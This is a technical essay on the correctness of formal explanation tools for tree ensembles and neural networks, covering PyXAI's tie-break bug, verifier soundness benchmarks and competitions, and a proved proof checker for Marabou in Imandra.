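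The evidence for these faults differs in strength. If an abductive explanation is insufficient, the tester can publish the counterexample, and anyone can run it through the forest. Redundancy is harder to confirm, because it means that a smaller set works for all inputs. Readers must trust the tester's solver and translation of the forest, or check a proof. The reverse is true of contrastive explanations, because a single input can show that a smaller change is enough, but only a proof can show that no change works.

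In their reply, PyXAI's developers write that insufficient explanations "do not look so frequent in practice", and that the discrepancies are numerous, especially over minimality. They do not repeat the study's percentages.

Any test of minimality must also use the right kind of explanation. PyXAI computes several kinds, and its developers warn that some may contain unnecessary parts. One of these is the majoritary reason, which forces more than half of the trees, each considered separately, to vote for the predicted class. In their 2026 talk, Audemard and colleagues show a forest of three trees with four yes-or-no features, all equal to 1 in the example. Fixing features 1 and 4 guarantees a yes prediction. The second tree then always votes yes, and the other two never vote no together, because the first can vote no only if feature 3 is 0 and the third only if feature 3 is 1. But {1,4} is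 not a majoritary reason, because only the second tree is forced to vote yes when each tree is considered separately. One majoritary reason is {1,3,4}, in which feature 3 is unnecessary. PyXAI offers majoritary reasons because computing one takes only polynomial time. For a minimal explanation, a user has to request what PyXAI calls a sufficient reason.

### The tie-break bug

A forest with an even number of trees and two classes can produce a tied vote, so it needs a rule for choosing the class. PyXAI's developers admitted that they had not implemented this rule properly and that some explanations were incorrect as a result. They expect fewer such cases in forests with more trees, which is reasonable because exact ties become rarer. An odd number of trees would prevent ties, but even numbers are common. For example, the credit example in PyXAI's documentation uses 100 trees.

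The developers do not describe the faulty code in their reply, but the formulas in the 2026 talk show how such an error can arise. Each tree $i$ has a variable $y_i$ that can be true only if the tree votes for the class in question. For a forest of $m$ trees, the formula then requires

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i > \frac{m}{2}$$

The talk uses this strict majority for both classes. This is correct for the three trees in its example, but with an even number of trees, neither formula covers a tie.

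Suppose a forest has two trees and a tie counts as "no". The first tree votes yes when $x_1$ is 1, and the second when $x_2$ is 1. The forest therefore answers yes only if both features are 1. For the input (1,1), the correct abductive explanation is {1,2}. An explainer that requires a strict majority for "no" works as follows:

- Free feature 1. The second tree still votes yes, so two "no" votes are impossible. The explainer finds no counterexample and leaves the feature free.
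- Free feature 2 as well. Both trees vote no on (0,0), so feature 2 goes back to fixed.

The result is {2}, but this explanation is insufficient because the input (0,1) produces a tie, which counts as a "no". The same mistake makes the contrastive explanation too long. Changing feature 1 alone would give a "no", but the explainer looks for two "no" votes and reports that both features must change.

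The developers fixed the tie-break rule and published a script for each of the study's three examples. PyXAI's *Release Notes* list the fix under version 1.1.1 and cite the study.

### Feature values or conditions in the trees

The larger disagreement is over what an explanation consists of. In the study, an explanation is a set of features, each fixed at its value in the instance. In PyXAI, according to its *FAQ*, it is a set of conditions taken from the nodes of the trees, such as "$x_i$ is less than 10".

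The developers illustrate the difference with a forest that has a numerical feature $A$ and a yes-or-no feature $B$. The class is positive when

$$\bigl((A>5)\wedge\neg(A>30)\bigr)\vee\bigl((A>5)\wedge\neg B\bigr)$$

The instance is $A=25$, $B=0$, so the class is positive.

Under the study's definition, fixing $A$ at 25 is sufficient, because the first half of the rule then holds whatever $B$ is. Fixing $B$ alone is not sufficient, because $A$ could be 3. The only abductive explanation is therefore {A}, or "A = 25". Changing $A$ to 3 makes the class negative, and changing $B$ has no effect while $A$ is 25, so {A} is also the only contrastive explanation.

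PyXAI uses three conditions instead. For this instance, $A>5$ is true, $A>30$ is false and $B$ is false. An abductive explanation must include $A>5$, because otherwise $A$ could be 3. It must also include one of the other two conditions, because the class is negative when $A$ is 40 and $B$ is true. Either one is enough, so there are two abductive explanations. There are also two contrastive explanations, one making $A>5$ false and the other making both $A>30$ and $B$ true.

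| | Study's definition | PyXAI's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | A = 25 | A over 5 and not over 30; or A over 5 and B false |
| Contrastive | change A | bring A to 5 or below; or bring A over 30 and make B true |

The study's test would accept "A over 5 and not over 30" because it mentions only $A$. It would count "A over 5 and B false" as redundant because it mentions two features when one is sufficient. If the program drops conditions one at a time, their order determines which explanation it returns, and therefore whether that explanation passes the test.

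To show why the difference matters, the developers suppose that the model decides whether a patient may have a certain medication. $A$ is the patient's age, and $B$ is true if the patient has had a particular vaccine. A doctor given the explanation "A = 25" learns that the model approves the medication for any 25-year-old, vaccinated or not, but learns nothing about other ages. A doctor given "A over 5 and not over 30" learns that the model would also approve it for a seven-year-old. If the doctor knows that children should not take this medication, they can see immediately that something is wrong with the model.

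PyXAI's developers conclude that the doctor probably should not give the medication. That goes too far for this patient, who is 25, because the rule is about children. The doctor has learned that the model is faulty, and so has a good reason to report the fault and decide without the model. The developers' definition is clearly the more useful of the two for finding faults in a model.

It can also mislead a doctor, who could easily read "A over 5 and B false" and think the missing vaccine matters for this patient, even though vaccinating the patient would not change the decision. The study's definition avoids this mistake because none of its explanations include $B$.

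The developers have the stronger case on contrastive explanations. "Change A" does not give the direction or size of the change needed, and changing A to 26 would achieve nothing, whereas the conditions give the thresholds. The developers read the second contrastive explanation as advice to wait five years and get vaccinated, but a patient who is 30 is not over 30, so the wait is six years if ages are in whole years. The change would also turn an approval into a refusal, which few patients would want, so a refused loan would have been a better example.

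The study's authors do not object to ranges as such. Marques-Silva notes that conditions of the form "feature equals value" can be generalised to other relations, and the developers cite two papers by the study's authors on more general explanations. One covers "inflated" explanations, which start from a minimal set of features and then widen the values as far as the prediction allows. In the example, {A} widens from 25 to every value over 5 and up to 30, which is one of PyXAI's two explanations. This method would not produce "A over 5 and B false", because B is not in the minimal set. That explanation contains extra information because it also covers unvaccinated patients over 30. Whether this information justifies adding a second feature depends on what the doctor wants to know.

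### Conditions that cannot hold together

If a program treats "over 30" and "over 5" as separate yes-or-no variables, its solver can make the first true and the second false, even though every patient over 30 is also over 5. PyXAI prevents this with a domain theory, a set of formulas that describe how the conditions are related. For example, Audemard and colleagues include the rule that anyone aged at least 21 is also at least 18. Such rules follow from arithmetic, so they are safer than assumptions about the world, such as "men cannot be pregnant", an example constraint in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024).

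Without the theory, a contrastive explanation can be false. Suppose three trees vote on a loan. The first approves incomes of at least 30,000, the second approves incomes below 20,000, and the third approves anyone who has repaid an earlier loan. An applicant with an income of 18,000 and no repaid loan gets only the second tree's vote and is refused. A solver without the theory can make "at least 30,000" true while leaving "below 20,000" true, which gives two votes for approval. The explainer then reports that a different income could get the loan approved, although no income would. The applicant actually needs a repaid loan.

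The study reported errors of this kind. In its random-forest example, PyXAI's explanation was a condition on feature 1. PyXAI's developers reply that the domain theory should be switched on, and that the program then returns a correct explanation, a condition on feature 7. They give a similar answer for the study's boosted-tree example.

The theory also affects abductive explanations. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a boosted model of six small trees that classifies irises into three species. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4, the model gives Setosa a score of 0.72284. Whatever the flower's other measurements, Versicolor can reach at most 0.64125 and Virginica stays at −0.41645, so petal length alone is a sufficient explanation.

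The explanation should need only the condition "petal length below 2.45". But an explainer without the theory does not use the fact that a length below 2.45 is also below 4.75, so it can combine Setosa's score for short petals with Virginica's scores for long, wide ones. Virginica then reaches 0.42282 + 0.30170 = 0.72452 and narrowly beats Setosa. To exclude this impossible combination, the explainer has to add another condition, such as "petal width below 1.7". The resulting explanation is true but redundant, even under PyXAI's own definition when the theory is included.

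Users have to switch the theory on by declaring which features are numerical, categorical or binary when they start the explainer, according to the *Theories* page of PyXAI's documentation. The short example on PyXAI's home page includes a request for a contrastive explanation but omits this step.

The omission can be hard to notice in the output. In an example from the documentation, Alice, who earns 18,000 and has not repaid an earlier loan, is refused a new one. Without the theory, the program prints "f1 < 30" as the condition to change, where f1 is her income in thousands. With the theory, it prints the same line and a second option, an income of at least 20,000 and a repaid loan. In the first run, the line stands for an impossible applicant who earns at least 30,000 but less than 20,000. It would not mislead Alice, since an income of 30,000 would get her the loan, but she would not learn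 about the other option.

The developers can fairly say that a test of PyXAI should use the theory, since they explain it in the documentation. But on the home page they promise correct explanations to non-specialists, who are the least likely to know that they need to declare the feature types. It would be safer for PyXAI to require this declaration before it computes a contrastive explanation.

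### What a proof would have settled

The difference in definitions cannot explain a finding that an explanation is insufficient. If a set of conditions is sufficient in PyXAI's sense, every input that matches the instance on the features in those conditions also meets the conditions and gets the same class. The features are then sufficient in the study's sense as well. So if the study is right that the features are insufficient, the conditions are insufficient too, and the explanation is wrong under both definitions.

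The one exception arises because software often replaces a category such as "red, green or blue" with three yes-or-no columns. If the tester treats these columns as independent, the counterexample may be an object that is both red and green.

A similar argument applies to contrastive explanations. If a real input can meet the changed conditions and get a different class, then changing the features in those conditions can change the class. So if the study is right that changing those features can never change the class, the contrastive explanation is wrong under both definitions. However, the cause may be a missing declaration of feature types rather than a bug.

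Minimality does not carry over in this way. "A over 5 and B false" is minimal as a set of conditions but not as a set of features. The developers' definition can therefore account for many of the redundancy reports, though perhaps not all, because some explanations could also be redundant as sets of conditions. The developers write that the right definitions change the picture "a lot", but they give no new error rates. Repeating the study with their definition and the domain theory would show how many errors remain.

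If the developers had proved PyXAI correct in Coq before releasing it, they would probably have found the tie-break bug. A classifier defined in Coq must return a class for every input, so they would have had to specify what happens in a tie. The proof that the formulas match the forest would then have failed for even numbers of trees.

The same proof would not have settled the dispute over minimality. The developers would have proved the program against their own specification, which "A over 5 and B false" satisfies, but that explanation would still have been redundant under the study's specification. An attempt to prove PyXAI against the study's specification would have failed even if the code had no mistakes. Which specification suits a doctor falls under claim 1, that the definition fits the user's question, and people have to decide this by looking at what doctors do with explanations.

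For the domain theory, the outcome would depend on how the developers wrote the specification. If the specification required a contrastive explanation to lead to a real input with a different class, the proof would fail until they made the theory compulsory. If it mentioned only combinations of yes-or-no conditions, they could prove the program correct, but it would still give the loan applicant useless advice.

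A proof would also not show that PyXAI analyses the deployed model, which is claim 4. The voting rules could differ here too. In the 2026 talk each tree has one vote, but Izza and colleagues treat forests from Scikit-learn, a library PyXAI supports, as using weighted votes. Changes in how a library works can also cause errors. A PyXAI release after the tie-break repair corrected wrong predictions for XGBoost models. PyXAI's notes attribute these to a change in how XGBoost handles its base score, the starting value to which the trees add their scores. A proof of PyXAI's algorithms would not have prevented this error. Users can catch some errors of this kind by checking, for every instance they explain, that PyXAI and the deployed model predict the same class.

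## Neural-network explanations that rest on a verifier

A formal explainer for a neural network is usually a short loop that calls a much larger program, the verifier. A verifier takes a network and a property, and either proves the property for every input in a region or finds an input that violates it. It is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. The loop is simple enough to check by hand, so most of the risk of a false explanation comes from the verifier.

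### One query for every pixel

For example, a network may read handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It scores each digit and predicts the one with the highest score. To explain a prediction, someone first chooses a distance $\epsilon$, such as 0.25. The explainer then tries to free one pixel at a time, as for other models, but uses the verifier to check whether the predicted digit can change when the brightness of this pixel and of each pixel already freed may change by up to $\epsilon$. The pixel stays fixed unless the verifier proves that the predicted digit cannot change.

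The pixels still fixed at the end form a distance-restricted explanation. A set $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient within distance $\epsilon$ when

$$\forall \mathbf{x}\in\mathbb{F}.\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal{X}} x_i=v_i\ \wedge\ \max_i |x_i-v_i|\le\epsilon\Bigr]\rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x})=c$$

The image has 784 pixels, so the loop needs 784 queries. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, explaining one digit could take 13 hours. Freeing pixels in 4-by-4 blocks would need only 49 queries, but the explanation would be coarser.

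Each query covers infinitely many images, so the verifier works with ranges. Most of these networks consist of ReLU units, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. For every unit, the verifier computes a range that is certain to contain the unit's values. From these ranges it computes a lower limit on the margin between the predicted class's score and the best rival's. If that limit is above zero, no image in the region changes the class. If it isn't, the ranges may be too wide, so the verifier picks a unit whose input could have either sign, treats the two cases separately and computes tighter ranges for each. Meanwhile, it also searches for a counterexample.

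This method, called branch and bound, can double the number of cases with each unit it splits. Splitting 20 units can produce about a million cases, and splitting 100 can produce about $10^{30}$. Developers therefore set a time limit, and the verifier returns one of three results: proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive.

### What the distance limit gives up

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units:

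$$h_1=\max(0,\ 2x_1+x_3),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\ x_2-x_1-x_3)$$

The network predicts class 1 when $h_1\ge 4h_2$ and class 2 otherwise. For the input (1,1,3), $h_1$ is 5 and $h_2$ is 0, so the class is 1. If the explainer takes the features in the order 1, 2, 3, its answer depends on the distance:

| Distance | Explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | $x_2$ is at most 2 and $x_3$ at least 2, so $h_2$ stays 0 |
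| 2 | {3} | with $x_3=3$, $h_2$ stays 0, but (0,3,1) has class 2 |
| no limit | {2,3} | (0,4,3) has class 2, and so does (0,1,0) |

All three answers are correct. A set that is sufficient at one distance is also sufficient at every smaller one, so an explanation may be short only because somebody chose a small distance.

For the digit, a distance of 0.25 lets a black pixel turn dark grey but never white. The explanation therefore covers sensor noise and slight changes in lighting, but not a scratch or a stray pen stroke, which could change the class even if it touched only pixels outside the explanation. Whether this matters is part of claim 1, that the definition suits the user's question. It probably matters to a bank that reads scanned cheques.

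The limit makes the computation feasible and excludes the huge number of images that show nothing recognizable, which are of little interest.

### FaVeX and its unknown pixels

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, an explainer that needs less verifier time. Before its first query, FaVeX computes, for each pixel, a lower bound on the margin when only that pixel changes. It then starts with the pixels that have the highest bounds, since these are the most likely to be harmless.

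FaVeX first tries to free all the pixels with a single query. If that fails, it splits them in half and tries each half with a tenth of the usual time limit. Once it reaches a single pixel that it cannot free, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time. It can also start a new query from the cases into which the verifier split the last one. Its search for a counterexample starts from the previous best attempt and changes only the new pixel.

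On a digit network with 20 ReLU units, the plain loop took 183 seconds per image, binary search took 65 and FaVeX took 21. Explanations averaged 71 pixels with all three methods. The speedup was largest for traffic signs, where FaVeX was up to 16 times faster than binary search.

Speed alone does not help when the verifier cannot determine whether a feature can be free. De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on nine-feature breast-cancer data, at a distance of 0.6. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can be free, finds a counterexample for feature 6, runs out of time on 7, proves that 8 can be free, and runs out of time on 9. The usual explanation is {6,7,9}, although 7 and 9 may be included only because the verifier ran out of time.

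They propose a verifier-optimal explanation, which sorts the features into three groups. Invariants are features the verifier proved can vary without changing the class, counterfactuals are those for which it found an input with a different class, and unknowns are those on which it reached no answer. Unknowns belong to the explanation, but the explainer lets them vary in all later queries. In the example, feature 7 becomes unknown. With feature 7 free to vary, the verifier finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9, so the explanation is now {6,7,8,9}, with 7 marked as less important.

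However, the example does not satisfy De Palma and colleagues' own definition. One condition is that the verifier must fail to prove the class unchanged when the invariants and any one feature of the explanation vary together. In the first run, the verifier proved the class unchanged when features 1 to 5 and feature 8 varied together, so feature 8 is redundant and {6,7,9} is already sufficient. De Palma and colleagues state as a theorem that FaVeX always meets the definition, but their proof overlooks this case, which arises because FaVeX never tests a counterfactual without the unknowns. A proof assistant would not have accepted that step, though the mistake affects only the minimality of the explanations and not their sufficiency.

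For the same reason, a pixel labelled "counterfactual" may have no influence on the classification. Changing only the unknown and invariant pixels may already produce a counterexample that the verifier missed. If so, every later pixel has a counterexample too, whether or not it has any influence. A quick check would catch some of these cases by restoring the pixel's original value in the counterexample and running the network again. If the class still differs from the original, the pixel was not needed for the change.

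Allowing the unknowns to vary does make larger networks manageable. The table gives averages for digits. The last two rows are verifier-optimal explanations.

| Network | ReLU units | Distance | Images | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2 | 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 71 | 21 s |
| FC-50x2 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 83 | 48 s |
| CNN-3 | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 255 (160 counterfactual) | 10 min |
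| CNN-7 | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 457 (207 counterfactual) | 74 min |

With the usual definition, generating an explanation for CNN-7 took four hours per digit. The explanations contained 452 pixels but came with no counterexamples, so there was no evidence that any of those pixels mattered. For colour photographs, an explanation took seven hours with the usual definition and just under two with the new one.

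An explanation of 457 pixels covers 58% of the image, so it explains little. De Palma and colleagues suggest looking at the counterfactual pixels first, and in their examples these outline a plausible change from one digit to another. But there are only three images, and the networks, CNN-3 and CNN-7, are favourable cases because they are small by current standards and were trained with a method that makes networks easier to verify.

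### VeriX, SpEXplAIn and ViTaX

The plain loop comes from an earlier tool, VeriX, and binary search from its successor, VeriX+. De Palma and colleagues ran both strategies with their own verifier, so their figures compare the strategies, not the original programs. The order of the pixels greatly affected the size of the explanations. For traffic signs on FC-50x2, VeriX's order gave explanations of 852 pixels on average, while the orders of VeriX+ and FaVeX gave 290 and 287. For digits on the same network, VeriX+'s order did slightly better than FaVeX's, with 77 pixels against 83.

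SpEXplAIn, the tool that Kolárik and colleagues describe, can express how features act together. It translates the network into formulas for a solver, which proves that the network cannot assign the given input another class. SpEXplAIn then applies Craig interpolation to that proof. If two formulas $A$ and $B$ contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula that follows from $A$, still contradicts $B$ and uses only the variables they share. Here $A$ encodes the input, and $B$ encodes the network predicting a different class. The interpolant is therefore a condition on inputs that guarantees the same class.

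For the small network above, {1,3} is an abductive explanation of (1,1,3), so $x_1=1$ and $x_3=3$ guarantee class 1. The more general condition $x_1+x_3\ge 4$ also guarantees class 1, because $x_2$ is at most 4 and $h_2$ therefore stays at 0. This condition covers far more inputs and shows that a high $x_3$ can make up for a low $x_1$, which no list of features can show. With hundreds of pixels, though, such conditions can become long combinations of inequalities that few people could read.

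Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, object that existing methods treat all mistakes alike, although a car that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is in more danger than one that mistakes it for a "no passing" sign. In their tool, ViTaX, the user names the dangerous class. The tool ranks the pixels by how strongly they influence a change to that class, then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can vary without that class overtaking the correct one. The search takes about ten queries for 784 pixels.

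ViTaX highlights the pixels that may vary, whereas VeriX highlights those that must stay fixed, so someone used to one tool could easily misread the other. ViTaX's guarantee also covers only the named class, so the same changes might still make the network classify the stop sign as something else. This is a sensible trade-off for a safety argument about one hazard, as long as the argument covers the other hazards separately.

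### How a verifier's mistake reaches the explanation

If the verifier gives an inconclusive answer, the explainer keeps a pixel that it could perhaps have freed. The same happens after a false alarm, when the verifier reports a counterexample that does not change the class. In both cases the explanation is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. The explainer can catch false alarms by running the network on every reported counterexample.

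A false "proved" is more serious, because the explainer frees a pixel that matters and the explanation is no longer sufficient. If this happens only once, the explanation will also be suspiciously long. The freed pixels already allow a change of class, so a correct verifier cannot prove that any larger set is safe to free, and the explainer keeps every later pixel.

A bug that recurs in every query leaves no such trace. The explainer keeps freeing pixels and returns a short, clear explanation that looks better than a correct one. FaVeX is especially vulnerable because its first query covers all the pixels. A false "proved" on that query produces an empty explanation, which the user would read as a guarantee that no change within the distance can affect the class. In ViTaX, the same kind of error would overstate the network's robustness against misclassifying the stop sign as a speed limit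 sign.

A second verifier can recheck the finished explanation with one query, which adds little computation. This guards against a bug in the first verifier only if the two do not share the faulty code.

### Hidden counterexamples

A verifier's false proofs are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer to difficult problems. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set about vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No other tool found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

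*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides networks with known counterexamples that are hard to find. Verifiers usually begin with a quick attack, which starts from random points in the region and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that most reduces the margin. This attack would find an obvious counterexample and end the test before the verifier attempted a proof.

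For each test, Zhou and colleagues drew a random input and label and planted a counterexample near the edge of the allowed region. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals: to misclassify the planted point and to classify correctly every point that the attack found. Two techniques made this work:

- They stopped pushing once the network misclassified the planted point by a margin of 0.01, since a bigger mistake is easier for an attack to find.
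- They kept up to 300 recent attack points for each input in the training data, because training on new points alone tended to undo what the network had learnt from old ones. With only the latest point, they could not hide a single counterexample.

Afterwards they ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every case in which an attack succeeded. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they measured, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified point.

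Three of the four verifiers tested reported false properties as proved. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so for 10 of the 20 false properties of networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. Those results used one of the two methods that both verifiers offer for splitting a problem into cases, and both made fewer errors with the other method. The 2023 version of Marabou reported as proved 10 of 18 false properties of networks with tanh units and 19 of 20 false properties of vision transformers.

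The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both compute their ranges with the library auto_LiRPA, which assumed that pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. When they did, it computed wrong ranges without warning. Rechecking an explanation from one of these verifiers with the other might therefore have missed the error. The developers of auto_LiRPA fixed the bug, and both verifiers now include the fix. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to the commercial solver Gurobi.

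Zhou and colleagues found no false results from the verifiers they tested on ordinary ReLU networks without pooling, the kind that FaVeX explains. They did not test OVAL, the verifier that FaVeX uses.

Passing the benchmark is weak evidence of soundness. The fourth verifier, PyRAT, made no false claims, but it failed to prove any of the pooling networks' regular properties, meaning those without a planted counterexample. A verifier that always timed out would also pass. Zhou and colleagues deliberately modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to skip a random share of the cases in each proof. On the four networks they tried, the benchmark first exposed the fault when the verifiers skipped between 38% and 45% of new cases. A verifier that skipped a third of its cases would therefore have passed, although they present the result as a success.

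### The 2025 competition

In the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, a tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools. The organisers usually do not know the correct answers. When tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample must produce it, and the organisers run the network on it to check. A tool that wrongly claims a proof therefore loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

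The organisers discovered that some counterexamples changed the outcome on one computer but not on another, because of rounding. They therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how many "proved" answers the second rule overturned in the main track:

| Tool | "Proved" answers accepted under the strict rule | Overturned under the tolerant rule |
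|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 12 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 382 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 18 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 19 |

An overturned answer is not necessarily a bug, since a near miss may not be a real violation. The distinction hardly matters for an explanation, because a pixel that can bring two classes to a virtual tie cannot safely be treated as irrelevant. Under the strict rule, SobolBox still had 55 errors, NeuralSAT had 5 and CORA had 2. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not all the errors are false proofs.

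SobolBox tests sample points instead of attempting a proof, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound. One set of test problems consisted of 100 logical formulas rewritten as networks, so the right answers were known. SobolBox got 10 right and 33 wrong, while α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100.

NNV's errors are less obvious to a user. On a set of 200 image-classification problems, it reported 190 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29. The two tools must have disagreed on at least 19 problems, yet both received full points under the strict rule. NNV's developers had added a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the disagreements. When such a tool returns "proved", an explainer that uses it cannot determine whether the result is a proof or a statistical estimate.

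α,β-CROWN won under both rules, without a recorded error in the main track. This is reassuring, but the year before it had been "proving" false properties of pooling networks, and it took specially built networks to reveal the problem. Kaulen and colleagues name a longer-term goal that would make such errors much easier to catch: requiring every tool to output a proof with each "proved" answer, which a separate program could check.

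## A proved checker for the verifier's answers

The verifier Marabou can output a proof, called a certificate, with some of its "proved" answers. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this feature and describe it in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Marabou is a large program with many optimisations, and proving all of it correct would be close to impossible. With a certificate, a much smaller program can check the answer. In 2025 another team completed such a checker and proved it correct in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover.

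Only "proved" answers need a certificate, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

### What a certificate contains

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, published in September 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues use a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units. Unit 1 receives $z_1$ and outputs $f_1$, unit 2 receives $z_2$ and outputs $f_2$, and the network outputs $y$:

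$$z_1=2x_1+x_2,\qquad z_2=x_2-x_1,\qquad y=2f_2-f_1$$

Suppose an output between 4 and 5 would be dangerous. Marabou looks for numbers that satisfy all the equations with $y$ in that range. The limits on the inputs imply that $f_1$ lies between 0 and 3 and $f_2$ between 0 and 1. With everything on one side, the third equation is

$$2f_2-f_1-y=0$$

The left side is at most −2, which it reaches when $f_2$ is 1, $f_1$ is 0 and $y$ is 4. It can never be 0, so the network cannot produce the dangerous output.

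The vector (0,0,1) is enough to prove this. The checker multiplies the three equations by 0, 0 and 1 and adds the results. It then sets each variable to whichever of its limits makes the sum largest, and accepts the proof if the sum is below zero.

This test works because of the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear constraints. Let $A\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{0}$ be the equations and $\mathbf{l}\le\mathbf{x}\le\mathbf{u}$ the limits. Then either some $\mathbf{x}$ satisfies them all, or there is a vector $\mathbf{w}$ for which the combined equation $\mathbf{w}^{\top}A\mathbf{x}=c_1x_1+\dots+c_nx_n=0$ has

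$$\sum_{c_i>0}c_i\,u_i+\sum_{c_i<0}c_i\,l_i<0$$

The two cannot both be true, because a solution makes every equation equal 0, so any sum of their multiples is also 0. The lemma also guarantees that a suitable vector exists whenever the linear constraints contradict one another. Marabou can find this vector with little computation, because its linear solver adds multiples of equations and only has to record which multiples it used.

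ReLU units are not linear, so Marabou may have to check two cases for a unit. It adds a variable for each unit, $a_i=f_i-z_i$, which is never negative and is 0 when the unit passes its input on unchanged. The toy network now has five equations, and the vector above becomes (0,0,1,0,0).

A harder question is whether $y$ can lie between 1.5 and 2. No vector can rule this out directly, because the linear constraints have a solution: both inputs at 0, $f_1=0$, $f_2=1$ and $y=2$. This solution breaks only the ReLU rule, since unit 2 would turn an input of 0 into an output of 0. If Marabou splits on unit 2, each case has its own contradiction:

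| Unit 2 | Added constraint | Vector | Combined equation | Greatest left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | $f_2=0$ | (0,0,1,0,0) | $2f_2-f_1-y=0$ | −1.5 |
| Active | $a_2=0$ | (−1,2,1,1,−2) | $x_2-4x_1-a_1+2a_2-y=0$ | −0.5 |

The certificate is a tree that branches at each split and has a vector at each leaf. The checker confirms that every split covers both cases of a real ReLU unit and that every leaf contains a contradiction. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou chose its splits or whether they were necessary.

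These trees can become very large. Deciding whether a property of a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so if every "proved" answer had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which would be very surprising.

Marabou can avoid some splits with bound-tightening lemmas. For example, if a ReLU unit's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. This follows from the ReLU rule, so for each lemma the certificate names the rule and includes a vector that proves the bound Marabou started from.

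### Why the C++ checker was not enough

In 2022 Isac and colleagues tested certificates on 45 networks for preventing aircraft collisions. They checked four properties of each network, and Marabou found no counterexample in 113 of the 180 cases. The certificates for those 113 cases had over 1.46 million leaves in all, or about 13,000 each. Writing them added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average.

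The checker rejected 77 of the leaves, from 16 of the 113 certificates. Isac and colleagues ran cvc5, a general solver for logic and arithmetic, on all 77, and it confirmed within 20 seconds per leaf that the constraints contradicted one another. Marabou's answers were therefore right, assuming cvc5 was correct, but some of its proofs were wrong, probably because of rounding.

They proposed trusting the checker without a proof because it does little more than walk through a tree and add up multiples of equations, and it never divides. It is reasonable to expect such a simple program to avoid most programming mistakes. But the checker is written in C++ as part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits, and rounding was one of the reasons for distrusting the verifier.

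Rounding can make a checker accept a false proof. For example, the combined equation $x_1-x_2-x_3=0$ has a solution when $x_1$ is at most 0.3, $x_2$ at least 0.1 and $x_3$ at least 0.2, because the maximum of the left side is exactly 0. Standard floating-point arithmetic cannot store these decimals exactly and computes the maximum as about $-3\times10^{-17}$. A checker that tested only the sign would accept this as a contradiction. The developers could require the result to be below zero by some margin, but they would then have to show that the margin is always large enough.

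### What the Imandra proof covers

In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) say they chose Imandra because it calculates with exact numbers of any length, so the checker never rounds. Imandra also let them write the checker and its proof in the same language, so the theorem is about the program itself instead of a separate model of it. At that stage, they had proved only some linear algebra facts that the full proof would need.

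The 2025 version proves the whole tree-checking algorithm sound, meaning that if the checker accepts a certificate, no values satisfy the equations, limits and ReLU rules in the query. The proof starts at the leaves, where it needs only the easy half of the Farkas lemma, that a valid vector rules out a solution. The checker's soundness doesn't depend on the other half, which guarantees that a vector exists for Marabou to write whenever there is no solution.

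Desmartin and colleagues prove that every solution of a query is also a solution of at least one of the two cases it is split into. For a ReLU split, this holds because a unit with a negative input outputs 0, and any other unit has $a_i=0$. So if neither case has a solution, the original query has none. Applying this repeatedly from the leaves upward shows that the root query has no solution if none of the leaves do.

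The printed lemma about ReLU splits mistakenly sets the upper limit of an active unit's input to 0, when it should set the lower limit. A unit with an input of 2 would then belong to neither case, and the lemma would be false. The program printed in the same paper uses the right limits. Imandra would have rejected a proof of the misprinted lemma, but readers of a proof on paper could easily miss the mistake.

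The theorem does not cover the bound-tightening lemmas for ReLU units. Desmartin and colleagues have written code to check them but have not proved it correct, and they switched the lemmas off in their tests. This is a serious limitation because Marabou relies on these lemmas for larger problems. Users must either trust the unproved code or turn the lemmas off and get longer trees.

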